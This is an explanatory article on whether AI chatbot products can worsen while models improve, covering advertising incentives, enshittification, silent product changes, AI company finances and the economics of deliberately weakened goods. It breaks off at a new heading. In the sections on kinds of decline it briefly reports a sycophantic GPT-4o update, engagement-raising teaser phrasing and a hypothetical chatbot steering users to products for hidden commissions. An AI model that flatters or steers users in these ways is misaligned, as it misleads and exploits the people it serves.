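# Can AI products get worse while the underlying models improve? Monetisation pressure, engagement incentives and disclosure

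## The claim, and what "getting worse" means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), networks that companies train on enormous amounts of text. Running a trained model, which engineers call "inference", costs money every time somebody asks a question. Companies pay for it with subscriptions, fees from business customers, advertising and, so far, a good deal of investors' money. The models have improved so fast that enthusiasts like to say today's AI is the worst anyone will ever use. Prospect's *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025) attributes the phrase to the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick. The claim may not hold for the products that companies build from the models, even if it holds for the models themselves.

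Rufus Rock and colleagues, in *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, argued on 25 November 2025 that it may not. They wrote for the AI Disclosures Project, a research group that studies what AI companies should have to reveal about their business. Their example is a candle. Rock wanted one that smelled somewhere between a pine forest and an old bookshop, a request that Amazon's search box could do nothing with. ChatGPT took the description as it stood and returned five recommendations, and Rock bought one of them. The search went well, on Rock's account, because the model had absorbed the honest opinions of people who had tried the candles, and because the need for profit had not yet warped the results. Rock doubts that this will last. Laid out as steps, the argument runs:

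1. The companies that run chatbots lose money on them.
2. Investors want their money back, so the companies must earn more from the people who use the chatbots.
3. The revenue models within easy reach, advertising above all, reward a company for serving its users less well.
4. Users cannot easily see when a company has made that trade.
5. So chatbots may get worse as products even while the technology advances.

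The argument depends mostly on the claim about revenue models. Rock supports it with a figure from Amazon, whose shoppers click 14 times on average before buying. Each click is another chance to show an advert, and a chatbot that got the shopper to the right candle in two clicks would threaten that income. Rock calls this income an attention rent, meaning profit from steering people's attention to whatever pays the platform rather than to what suits them best. The essay is less explicit in claiming that users cannot see the trade, but its remedies depend on that claim, since Rock wants companies to disclose how they make money from a model and which operating metrics they manage by.

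The conclusion is only that AI products may get worse, and Rock gives a counterexample. Amazon credits its shopping chatbot, Rufus, with $10 billion in additional sales, and customers who use it are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. The 60% figure may overstate the chatbot's effect, because people who open a shopping assistant were probably already closer to buying. Still, if a chatbot can earn money by helping people find what they want, decline is not inevitable. Rufus is no longer an entirely clean counterexample, though, because Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) lists it among the chatbots that now carry adverts.

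ChatGPT still had no adverts when Rock published the essay, which compared the moment to the early days of Google, when a search returned ten plain blue links. Less than eight weeks later, on 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in the free version. Perplexity and Microsoft had already put them into their AI products, as Schneier on Security notes. So the prediction that advertising would come was safe. It is harder to establish whether the answers got worse as a result.

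A product can also get worse without its owner changing anything, and for reasons unrelated to the owner's finances. Rock describes merchants filling forums and review sites with machine-written praise in the hope that a chatbot will repeat it. Prospect describes a similar problem in web search, where the search engines' servers and algorithms improved but spammers and affiliate marketers outpaced them.

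### Enshittification

Rock calls the danger "enshittification", a term from the writer Cory Doctorow, who set out its stages in January 2023 in *Tiktok's enshittification*, on the blog Pluralistic. In Doctorow's account, a platform first treats its users well. Once they find it hard to leave, it exploits them to benefit its business customers. Once those customers also find it hard to leave, it takes the value back from them and keeps it, and then the platform dies.

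Doctorow's example is Amazon, which for years sold goods below cost with investors' money and ran a clean, useful search. Prepaid shipping and ebooks that worked only with Amazon's own apps made customers reluctant to shop elsewhere. Sellers followed the customers, and Amazon charged them low commissions at first. By 2023, Doctorow wrote, it was taking more than 45% of the sale price in fees and making sellers bid against each other for the top of the search results. The first stage resembles the chatbot business as Rock describes it, with investors funding a service sold below cost. In the same post, Doctorow doubted that Google could build a chatbot for search without later making its results worse, given how much its managers and shareholders stood to gain from doing so.

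In April 2026, Doctorow's Pluralistic post *The enshittification multiverse* extended the term "enshittification" beyond digital platforms. It defines enshittification as deliberately reducing other people's choices, then using the resulting lock-in to make things worse for them and better for oneself. Doctorow thinks AI products are prone to this because their ordinary errors can hide deliberate harm. If a chatbot recommends an inferior product that pays its owner a higher commission, outsiders can't tell whether the recommendation was a trick or a mistake. An AI company could also use traditional methods, such as raising prices, inserting adverts or sending questions to cheaper models. But Doctorow writes that "the enshittification will take care of itself" if the companies go bankrupt, as he expects them to.

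Software bugs, safety restrictions and a web full of spam can all make a chatbot worse, but none of them is enshittification on this definition. The word therefore covers only part of what users complain about.

### The model and the product

The models themselves are improving. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, half of which had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours, and measured how often human judges found an agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

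Anthropic measured that score with the model set to high effort, so the 41.3% does not apply to someone using the same model on a lower setting. This illustrates the difference between the underlying model and the deployed product. The underlying model is the trained network whose ability researchers measure under test conditions, and the deployed product is what reaches the user. Several layers lie between the two, and the company controls all of them.

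The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places ahead of whatever the user types. The company can change the chatbot's behaviour by editing these instructions, without any new training. In January 2026, OpenAI made one of its models more conversational by updating the system prompt, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

Next, the company may choose which model gets the question, which is called routing. ChatGPT used to send some of its free users' harder questions to a more powerful reasoning model without their asking. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reported that OpenAI ended this on 11 December 2025 and said the change gave users more control. Paying customers' questions can be routed too. From March 2026, subscribers who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, which does not appear in the menu.

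Reasoning effort is the setting for how much computation a model uses to think before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of ChatGPT's thinking levels, saying that users prefer faster responses. It also accidentally lowered the "Extended" level and did not restore it until 4 February. For more than three weeks, users who had chosen Extended got less thinking than OpenAI intended. This was a silent change, meaning one that a company makes to a product without telling its users. OpenAI could not have announced it in advance because the change was unintentional.

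Usage limits restrict how much a person can use a given model. In June 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Go plans could send 160 messages every three hours before a smaller model took over, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Memory determines how much of the earlier conversation the model can draw on. When a chat fills up, ChatGPT may offer to continue in a new one with a summary, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* warns that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction. ChatGPT also shows adverts in a "sponsored" section under the answer. In an example from Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), a question about Caesar salad may bring up a brand of dressing.

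How much these layers matter became clear in the spring of 2026, when users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become stupid and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
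- On 26 March it tried to speed up the resumption of idle sessions by clearing out the model's old reasoning once. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so Claude carried on working while losing the record of why it had done what it had done. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped most final answers at 100 words and the text between actions at 25. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and the line came out on 20 April.

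Developers who sent their requests straight to the model through Anthropic's programming interface (the API) were unaffected. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that "The models themselves were not to blame" in a link post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The models were improving at the time. The word limits, which made the product worse, shipped on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. When Anthropic's engineers later asked Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 to review the code that contained the bug, only Opus 4.7 found it.

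The episode shows that a product can get worse while the model behind it does not, but it offers little support for Rock's explanation of why that would happen. Anthropic said it wanted to improve speed and reduce wordiness. Less thinking and shorter answers also save computing costs, but nothing in the account points to money as the motive, although the account is Anthropic's own. The episode does support the claim that users cannot easily see what has changed, since Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce the problems.

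### Four kinds of decline

People who say a chatbot has got worse may mean different things. Often they mean that its answers are less accurate or less thorough than the model could have made them, as happened with Claude Code.

They may instead mean that it is less loyal. The answer can be as fluent and well informed as ever, but it serves somebody other than the person who asked. Doctorow's chatbot with the hidden commission would be an example. The beneficiary need not be an advertiser. Prospect recounts that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk disliked the answer, and by the next day Grok was naming low fertility rates, which is Musk's own view.

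A chatbot can also get worse in its effects on users, which is hard to measure because they may enjoy the change. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was sycophantic, meaning it told users what pleased them at the expense of what was true or useful. In March 2026 OpenAI cut back on "teaser-style phrasing", such as ending an answer with "You'll never believe…". Flattery and teasers may well raise engagement, meaning how often, how long and how regularly people use a product. A company that measured only engagement would count them as improvements.

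Finally, the user may simply get less for the same price. *Why AI feels worse (even as it gets better)* (Jackson, 2026) compares this to shrinkflation, giving the example of a tub of Quality Street chocolates that went from 600 to 550 grams while its price rose. Jackson argues that access to chatbots' abilities is shrinking, even if the abilities themselves may not be, as companies introduce credits and plans at $100 a month or more. Some prices have fallen, however. Anthropic charges developers $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that it writes, down from $10 and $50 for the weaker Fable 5.1.

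These declines can happen together. In 2026 Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, tightened its limits for free users, added a lot of adverts and replaced several well-liked models with a new set. In 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*, one user said the new model felt "lobotomized". A feedback thread on the model drew about 1,000 comments, nearly all hostile. The comments are good evidence that users were unhappy, but not of how the new models compare with the old. Not everything users objected to came from the need for money. The company also added content filters and age checks while it faced lawsuits from the families of users who had killed themselves.

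### Worse than what?

A complaint that a product has got worse also needs a point of comparison. The obvious one is the same product a year ago. Another is the product the company could offer today with the models it already has. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions, as they do for the free version of ChatGPT.

In May 2025, free users could send a limited number of messages to GPT-4o before a smaller model took over. Since August 2026 they have been able to send unlimited text messages to GPT-5.6 Luna, and Engadget reports that asking it to think longer does not count against a separate limit. The free product is certainly better than it was in 2025 in quantity, and very probably in quality, but it is still well short of what OpenAI could deliver. Luna is the smallest of the GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI keeps the larger ones, Terra and Sol, for paying users. It also gives free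 users less memory and puts adverts under their answers.

A product that falls short in this sense doesn't always give users grounds for complaint. Large models cost more to run, and it would be odd to say that every free service has declined because a paid one is better. Users have a stronger complaint when the better version would need no extra computing, as when a recommendation is chosen for the commission it earns.

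An average improvement can also hide losses for some users. On 2 August 2025, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse to hold a funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had shut down after releasing Claude 4. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that they missed its voice. A higher benchmark score did not make up for that. Users can also get less capable answers. Fable 5.2 has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and when they flag a question in one of Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable model usually answers it. A biologist with a legitimate question may therefore get a worse answer than Fable 5.2 could give, for reasons of safety rather than revenue. Anthropic lets researchers in that position apply for looser safeguards.

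## Whether general-purpose chatbots make money

Rock's argument starts from the claim that companies lose money on the chatbots they run. A stronger version is that nobody has found a profitable business model for a general-purpose chatbot. Both claims were hard to dispute when Rock was writing in November 2025, but they became easier to dispute when Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI still spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns. Whether a company is "making money" also depends on which line of its accounts is used.

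### Reading the accounts

AI companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI ended September 2026 with a run rate of roughly $50 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its revenue from July to September was $10 billion, which would make $40 billion over a year. Both figures can be right, because sales were growing during the quarter and the run rate reflects only the end of it.

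Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of inference, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Operating profit is what remains of gross profit after the company pays for staff, marketing, offices and research, including the training of new models. Companies often also publish an "adjusted" operating profit, which leaves out pay in shares and sometimes other charges. Net profit includes everything else, such as interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owns or owes. Operating cash flow is the cash received from running the business minus the cash spent running it.

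Answering free users' questions costs money but brings in no subscription fees, so a company could count the cost as part of serving its customers or as a kind of marketing. OpenAI reportedly spent $300 million on sales and marketing in all of 2024, then $2 billion in the first half of 2025. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) suspect that the figure rose so much because the later one includes the cost of computing for free users.

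Whether the cost of serving free users is included makes a large difference to the gross margin. According to figures cited by Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI had revenue of about $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users and about $4 billion on inference for free users. The gross margin is about 66% if only paying users are counted, which is normal for a software company, and roughly a third if free users are included.

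### How a model can pay for itself while the company loses money

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have both argued that company-wide losses hide profitable models. As an invented example, suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model, which earns $2 billion after inference costs the next year. That same year, the company spends $4 billion on a successor. The first model has earned twice what it cost, but the company loses $2 billion that year. If the successor then earns $8 billion while the company spends $16 billion on a third model, the loss grows to $8 billion, even though both of the first two models earned twice what they cost. The losses end once spending on the next model stops growing so fast, provided that customers keep paying for the current one.

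Sevilla and colleagues checked this against GPT-5. OpenAI's costs and revenue are known only for the company as a whole, so they counted everything it sold between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Their estimates, which they revised in March 2026, are as follows.

| Line | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference, for paying and free users | $4 billion |
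| Gross profit | about $2 billion, or 30% of revenue |
| Staff who run and sell the models | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Operating result before research | close to zero |
| Research in the four months before GPT-5's release | $5 billion |

Several of these figures are educated guesses. For revenue, the three assumed smooth exponential growth from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion a month at the end of the year. For inference, they assumed that spending rose in step with revenue. For staff, they assumed that 40% of share pay went to people who run models and the rest to researchers. When they varied these assumptions, the gross margin stayed between 25% and 45%, and the operating margin before research ranged from a 30% loss to a 10% profit. OpenAI also reportedly owed Microsoft about 20%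 of its revenue, which would have pushed the result into a loss.

Research is the hardest cost to assign. OpenAI spent the $5 billion on all its research, some of which will have gone into later models, so counting the whole sum against GPT-5 overstates its costs. On the other hand, the estimate omits research on the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3, which GPT-5 presumably drew on. Still, GPT-5's gross profit would have covered its research costs only if they had been 40% of the estimate or less. A large part of the reason was the model's short life. At about $500 million of gross profit a month, it would have needed ten months to bring in $5 billion, but it lasted only four. This was partly due to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

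It was reasonable to conclude in January 2026, as Sevilla and colleagues did, that developing and running AI models lost money "at least for now". They thought other companies were plausibly in a similar position, and noted that Anthropic was expecting a gross margin of around 40%. They also thought the industry could well become profitable later, and compared it to Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023.

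### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has lost money faster than Uber did. According to Dina's summary of documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, its adjusted operating loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.9 billion in the third. Together, these losses equal about two-thirds of what Uber lost in 14 years.

Revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion over the same two quarters, so the adjusted operating margin improved from -150% to -109%. On that measure, the company lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 a quarter earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the growth to demand for newer models and business products.

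This is an improvement, but it does not yet point towards breaking even. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and the loss grew by $0.8 billion, so costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. If that ratio persisted, the margin would keep improving towards -24% but never reach zero. The ratio could change, because the costs include research, which OpenAI can slow down. But to reach profit by growing, a company has to add less than a dollar of cost for each extra dollar of revenue, and OpenAI did not do so between those two quarters.

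The adjusted figure also leaves out pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the operating loss to about $13.5 billion. None of these figures shows how much cash OpenAI used, which may be more or less than the operating loss.

### Anthropic's profit and its $80.7 billion loss

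Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. The company made these figures public on 26 October when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. A week later, it filed an amended version with third-quarter results.

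In the second quarter Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. Operating profit is calculated after research costs, so the quarter's revenue covered both running its current models and developing the next ones. Altman and Amodei's argument about individual models isn't needed to explain this result. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing that quarter, a little under half of its revenue. Two quarters earlier, it was earning less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

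In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $16,956 million, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. The company gave two main reasons in its amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It had rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and it had taken a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

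The table compares the two companies. Anthropic's adjusted results in dollars are calculated from its revenue and published margins, and its first-quarter operating loss from its half-year total.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Adjusted operating margin | Operating result with share pay and other charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second | $6.7 billion | -$10.1 billion | -150% | not known |
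| OpenAI, third | $10.0 billion | -$10.9 billion | -109% | about -$13.5 billion |
| Anthropic, first | $4.7 billion | about -$0.6 billion | -13% | about -$1.7 billion |
| Anthropic, second | $11.6 billion | about $2.2 billion | 19% | $1.0 billion |
| Anthropic, third | $17.0 billion | about $2.5 billion | 15% | -$0.6 billion |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's than it would under a shared method. It should not affect profit or loss in dollars, because Anthropic counts its partners' share as a cost.

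The same prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, calls it one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Of that sum, $72.4 billion comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's shares rise in value, the amount it owes the noteholders also rises, and accounting rules require it to record the increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company. The operating loss for the half-year was only $693 million, so most of the remaining $8.3 billion also came from outside the business of running and selling Claude.

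Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company is simply profitable, and points to its cash flow. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. By the end of September the total had reached $6.6 billion, according to the investor research site Sacra. So the third quarter added about $2.7 billion despite the operating loss.

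The operating result and cash flow are better guides than the net loss to whether AI companies can cover their costs. They support Mowshowitz's conclusion for 2026 so far, but over a very short period. Anthropic has had one quarter of operating profit, followed by a loss. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company also gave up about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters through price cuts and discounts. In its list of risks, Anthropic tells investors to expect further losses.

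### The bill for computing

Anthropic has also made large commitments to buy computing, which Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion in the October prospectus. The amended version raised the total to $895.4 billion, spread over about two decades. Some of this may never fall due, because arrangements worth $213.8 billion depend on conditions or allow for termination, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). But Tully found that in a group of contracts worth $630 billion, 70% by value were non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay for that capacity even if it doesn't have customers to use it.

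Anthropic must pay about $69.8 billion under its computing contracts in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion. If its revenue stopped growing, the contract payments would exceed it, leaving no revenue for salaries.

Nearly half of the total falls before the end of 2030, an average of about $100 billion a year. In the second quarter, its one profitable quarter, Anthropic spent just under half its revenue on computing. To keep that proportion, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, likewise thinks annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and is unsure whether it will. Anthropic can easily afford the commitments if demand for Claude Code and its other products keeps growing as it has, but it could struggle to pay if demand is close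 to saturation.

It is not in immediate danger. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds of its November stock market listing at $81.3 billion. Together these would cover more than three years of payments at the first year's rate. However, a company with fixed bills of this size is under pressure to increase its revenue even when it is profitable.

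### Chat, coding and business sales

Anthropic's profit doesn't show whether general-purpose chatbots make money, because most of its revenue seems to come from sources other than the public's use of Claude as a chatbot. Nearly half arrives through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where companies buy computing services. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million. In June, Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott told the trade publication MediaPost that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" (*Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*). Anthropic also wants Claude to move away from chat and become millions of autonomous collaborators that handle assignments lasting weeks, according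 to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

OpenAI has a much larger consumer business. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the company has more than 100 million paying users and that consumers and businesses each provide about half of its revenue. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, puts the business share at slightly more than half and says that business sales doubled in the third quarter. If so, they rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, while consumer revenue rose from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion. Roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's growth that quarter would have come from businesses, which means that even the company with the most popular chatbot is getting most of its new revenue from other products.

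There seems to be no public figure for the profit or loss on consumer chat alone at either company. Such a figure would be hard to calculate because the same models serve consumers, programmers and businesses, and a programmer may use one subscription for both coding and chat. The larger difficulty is deciding how much of the cost of training a model belongs to the chatbot. If OpenAI would have trained the model for its business customers anyway, one could argue that the chatbot needs to cover only its own inference and support costs. Paid chat probably covers those comfortably, judging by the 66% margin on OpenAI's paying customers in 2025, although that figure includes businesses. If the chatbot must also cover half the cost of research, it almost certainly loses money. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research in 2025, more than its entire revenue.

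Answering free users' questions cost OpenAI about $4 billion in 2025, much less than research did. The company would still have made a large loss if it had shut down the free version of ChatGPT.

### A dollar per user

Advertising is the obvious way to recover some of that $4 billion. But if a chatbot has a billion weekly users and its advertising revenue reaches an annual run rate of $1 billion, that is only $1 per user per year.

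Serving a free user costs more than that. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users at the end of 2025, most of whom paid nothing, and dividing $4 billion among them gives about $4.50 each. The true figure was probably higher, because ChatGPT had fewer users earlier in the year and some of the 900 million were subscribers. The cost may have risen or fallen since, because free users now get unlimited messages but from a small model. On the 2025 figure, adverts worth $1 per user would cover less than a quarter of the cost.

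A subscriber brings in far more. If the 100 million or so paying users account for all of OpenAI's $5 billion in quarterly consumer revenue, each pays about $50 a quarter, or $200 a year. This average is rough because some paying users may belong to business accounts and some of the revenue comes from adverts, but it is close to the $20 a month, or $240 a year, that OpenAI charged for ChatGPT Plus at its launch in 2023. Five million new subscribers paying $200 a year would bring in $1 billion a year, the same as adverts that earned $1 a year from each of a billion people.

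Advertising could still become worthwhile. Sevilla and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that adverts might add $2 billion to $15 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue without any user growth. That is about $2 to $17 a year for each of 900 million users.

| | Per user per year |
|---|---|
| Adverts, at $1 billion over a billion users | $1 |
| Adverts, on Epoch AI's range | $2 to $17 |
| Inference for a free user in 2025 | at least $4.50 |
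| Average paying user, third quarter of 2026 | about $200 |

At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, adverts would cover about half the cost of the free version, and at the top they would cover it more than three times over. Advertising could therefore plausibly cover the cost of a free chatbot's answers, though it would have to bring in several times more than $1 per user. Funding research this way is much harder. OpenAI's adjusted losses ran at nearly $120 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so $1 billion a year in advertising revenue would have covered about eight days of losses, and $15 billion about four months.

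A company that earns $1 from each free user and needs $5 has an incentive to show more adverts, charge more for each one, or make answers cheaper to produce. It can also try to persuade more people to subscribe, for example by keeping the free version noticeably worse than the paid one.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta, by contrast, do not need their chatbots to make money. Google earns very large profits from advertising on search and YouTube, and Meta from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. They can pay for Gemini and Meta AI out of those profits for as long as their shareholders accept it. Neither company reports its chatbot's profit or loss separately, so outsiders cannot tell whether these products cover their costs.

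Google and Meta may find their chatbots worth running even at a loss. If people start asking chatbots the questions they used to type into a search box, Google would rather they used Gemini than ChatGPT. Meta can use a chatbot to keep people inside its apps, where it already shows them adverts. The loss is then a cost of protecting the main business, much as free answers are a marketing cost for OpenAI.

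This is a problem for companies that have no other business to rely on. OpenAI cannot easily raise prices or fill ChatGPT with adverts while a richer rival offers something similar for free. Users benefit in the short run. Google and Meta can afford to offer generous free chatbots without adverts, but that does not give them a reason to keep doing so. Their profits come from selling attention to advertisers, and both have the sales staff, advertisers and technology to do the same with a chatbot whenever they choose.

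### What is left of the premise

Anthropic has shown that a company can make money by selling access to large language models. In the second quarter of 2026, it paid for inference, staff and research out of revenue and had $974 million left over. It is uncertain whether it can do this year after year, but that is a weaker objection than the claim that nobody can make money this way.

No company has shown that a chatbot for the general public, most of whose users pay nothing, can cover its full costs, including a fair share of research. Paid chat probably brings in much more than its inference costs. Free chat does not yet cover its inference costs, and whether it will once advertising has matured is uncertain. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows how their chatbots are performing financially.

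Rock's conclusion depends less on the premise than the order of the argument suggests. Amazon had been making operating profits for years when Doctorow accused it of ruining its search results, so a company does not have to be losing money to want more from its users. Losses mainly affect how long it can wait before seeking it. Google could run Gemini without adverts for a decade, whereas OpenAI has to keep persuading investors to cover a quarterly loss of more than $10 billion.

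## When lowering quality pays, and what restrains it

A company can gain from making its product worse whether or not it is already profitable. It cuts costs or earns more from advertisers, but risks losing customers. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many customers notice, how many of those leave, and how much profit each one brought in. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for ordinary goods.

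### Customers on the point of leaving

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analysed a monopoly that chooses the quality of its product as well as the price. Such a company closely watches the customers only just willing to buy, because it will lose them if it misjudges quality or price. It has less reason to care about customers who would stay anyway, and it can't tell from the price they pay how much they value quality.

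Suppose a chatbot company has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month and cost $12 to serve, so it makes $800 a month. Fifty are light users, who would pay at most $20 for the current service and $21 for a better one. The other fifty are heavy users, who would pay up to $22 for the current service and $28 for the better one. The improvement would cost $2 a month per subscriber. It is worth $350 a month to subscribers in total and would cost only $200, so it ought to happen. But if the company improves the service and charges $21, it keeps every subscriber and makes $700. If it charges $28, it loses the light users and also makes $700. Either way it makes less than the current $800, so it leaves the product alone.

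The same company could remove a feature worth $2 a month to heavy users and nothing to light ones without losing any customers. But if the wavering customers care most about quality, a monopoly may provide more of it than its average customer would want to pay for. Spence pointed out that a regulator would struggle to correct either mistake because it would need to know the average value of quality across all customers.

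### Weakened versions

The company in the example can raise its profit by selling two versions. If it keeps the present service at $20 and offers the better one at $26, heavy users are no worse off buying the better one, and the company makes $1,000 a month. Suppose it then deliberately makes the basic version worse, in a way that saves no money but lowers its value by $1 to light users and $3 to heavy users. It has to cut the basic price to $19. But the basic version is now a worse deal for heavy users, even at the lower price, so the company can charge them $28 for the better version, $2 more for the same product. Its profit rises to $1,050.

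Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, reported many cases of manufacturers deliberately weakening their own products. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) retells one of them, in which IBM brought out a cheaper laser printer in 1990 that ran at half the speed. PC Magazine discovered that it was the expensive printer with a few extra chips to slow it down. Tesla sold a car whose software limited a 75 kWh battery to 60 kWh, which drivers discovered when the full capacity became available during an evacuation of Florida. Deneckere and McAfee also showed that the practice can leave some people better off and nobody worse off, since a weakened version may reach customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, found that whether it pays depends on how much of the full product's value the damaged version keeps for different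 customers. In the example, the company profits because the damage bothers heavy users more than light ones.

Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, studied goods that are expensive to develop but free to copy and free to degrade. Once the product exists, giving everyone the best version costs nothing extra, so any weaker version is pure waste. A monopoly will still often sell weaker versions, and it will also invest too little in the best one. In their model, banning weaker versions would give more people the full product, but the seller would invest even less in its quality.

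Chatbots only partly fit this description, because every answer costs money to produce. Giving free users a smaller model saves money and also gives them a reason to subscribe, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive led to the decision. Restricting something that costs almost nothing to provide would be a clearer case of damage.

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, modelled a monopoly that sets the quality, amount of advertising and price of each plan. In the model, advertising can pay for useful service to people who would get none if the company relied on subscriptions alone. The middle plans, which carry some adverts, get worse. Subscribers on the top plan see no adverts and get the same service as before, but they pay more for it because the cheaper plan they could switch to has become less attractive. This theoretical result depends on the assumption that better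 answers make adverts more valuable, which Ji and colleagues did not measure.

### Quality that users cannot see

Unlike the customers discussed so far, chatbot users often don't know what they are getting, since they can't see which model answered or how long it was allowed to think. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what stops a company from promising high quality and delivering low quality when no court will enforce the promise. In their model, managers care only about money, but if a company cheats one customer, all customers know by the next purchase and none trusts it to deliver high quality again.

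The threat of losing future business is not enough in an ordinary competitive market, because the price only just covers the cost of good quality and an honest company earns no future profit that it could lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler concluded that at this price every company cheats. Customers expect this and refuse to pay for anything above the lowest quality they can verify, so nobody supplies the good product. A higher price gives a company reason to keep its promise, provided the profits it expects from staying in business are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned high wages because people had to trust them with precious metals.

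In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, Shapiro (1980) calculated that the price must exceed the cost of good quality by r(H − L), where H is that cost, L is the cost of the worst quality a seller can pass off as good, and r is the interest rate between one purchase and the next. Anything that delays discovery has the same effect as a higher interest rate. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), describes sellers who cut quality for a quick gain "before buyers catch on".

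### A worked model

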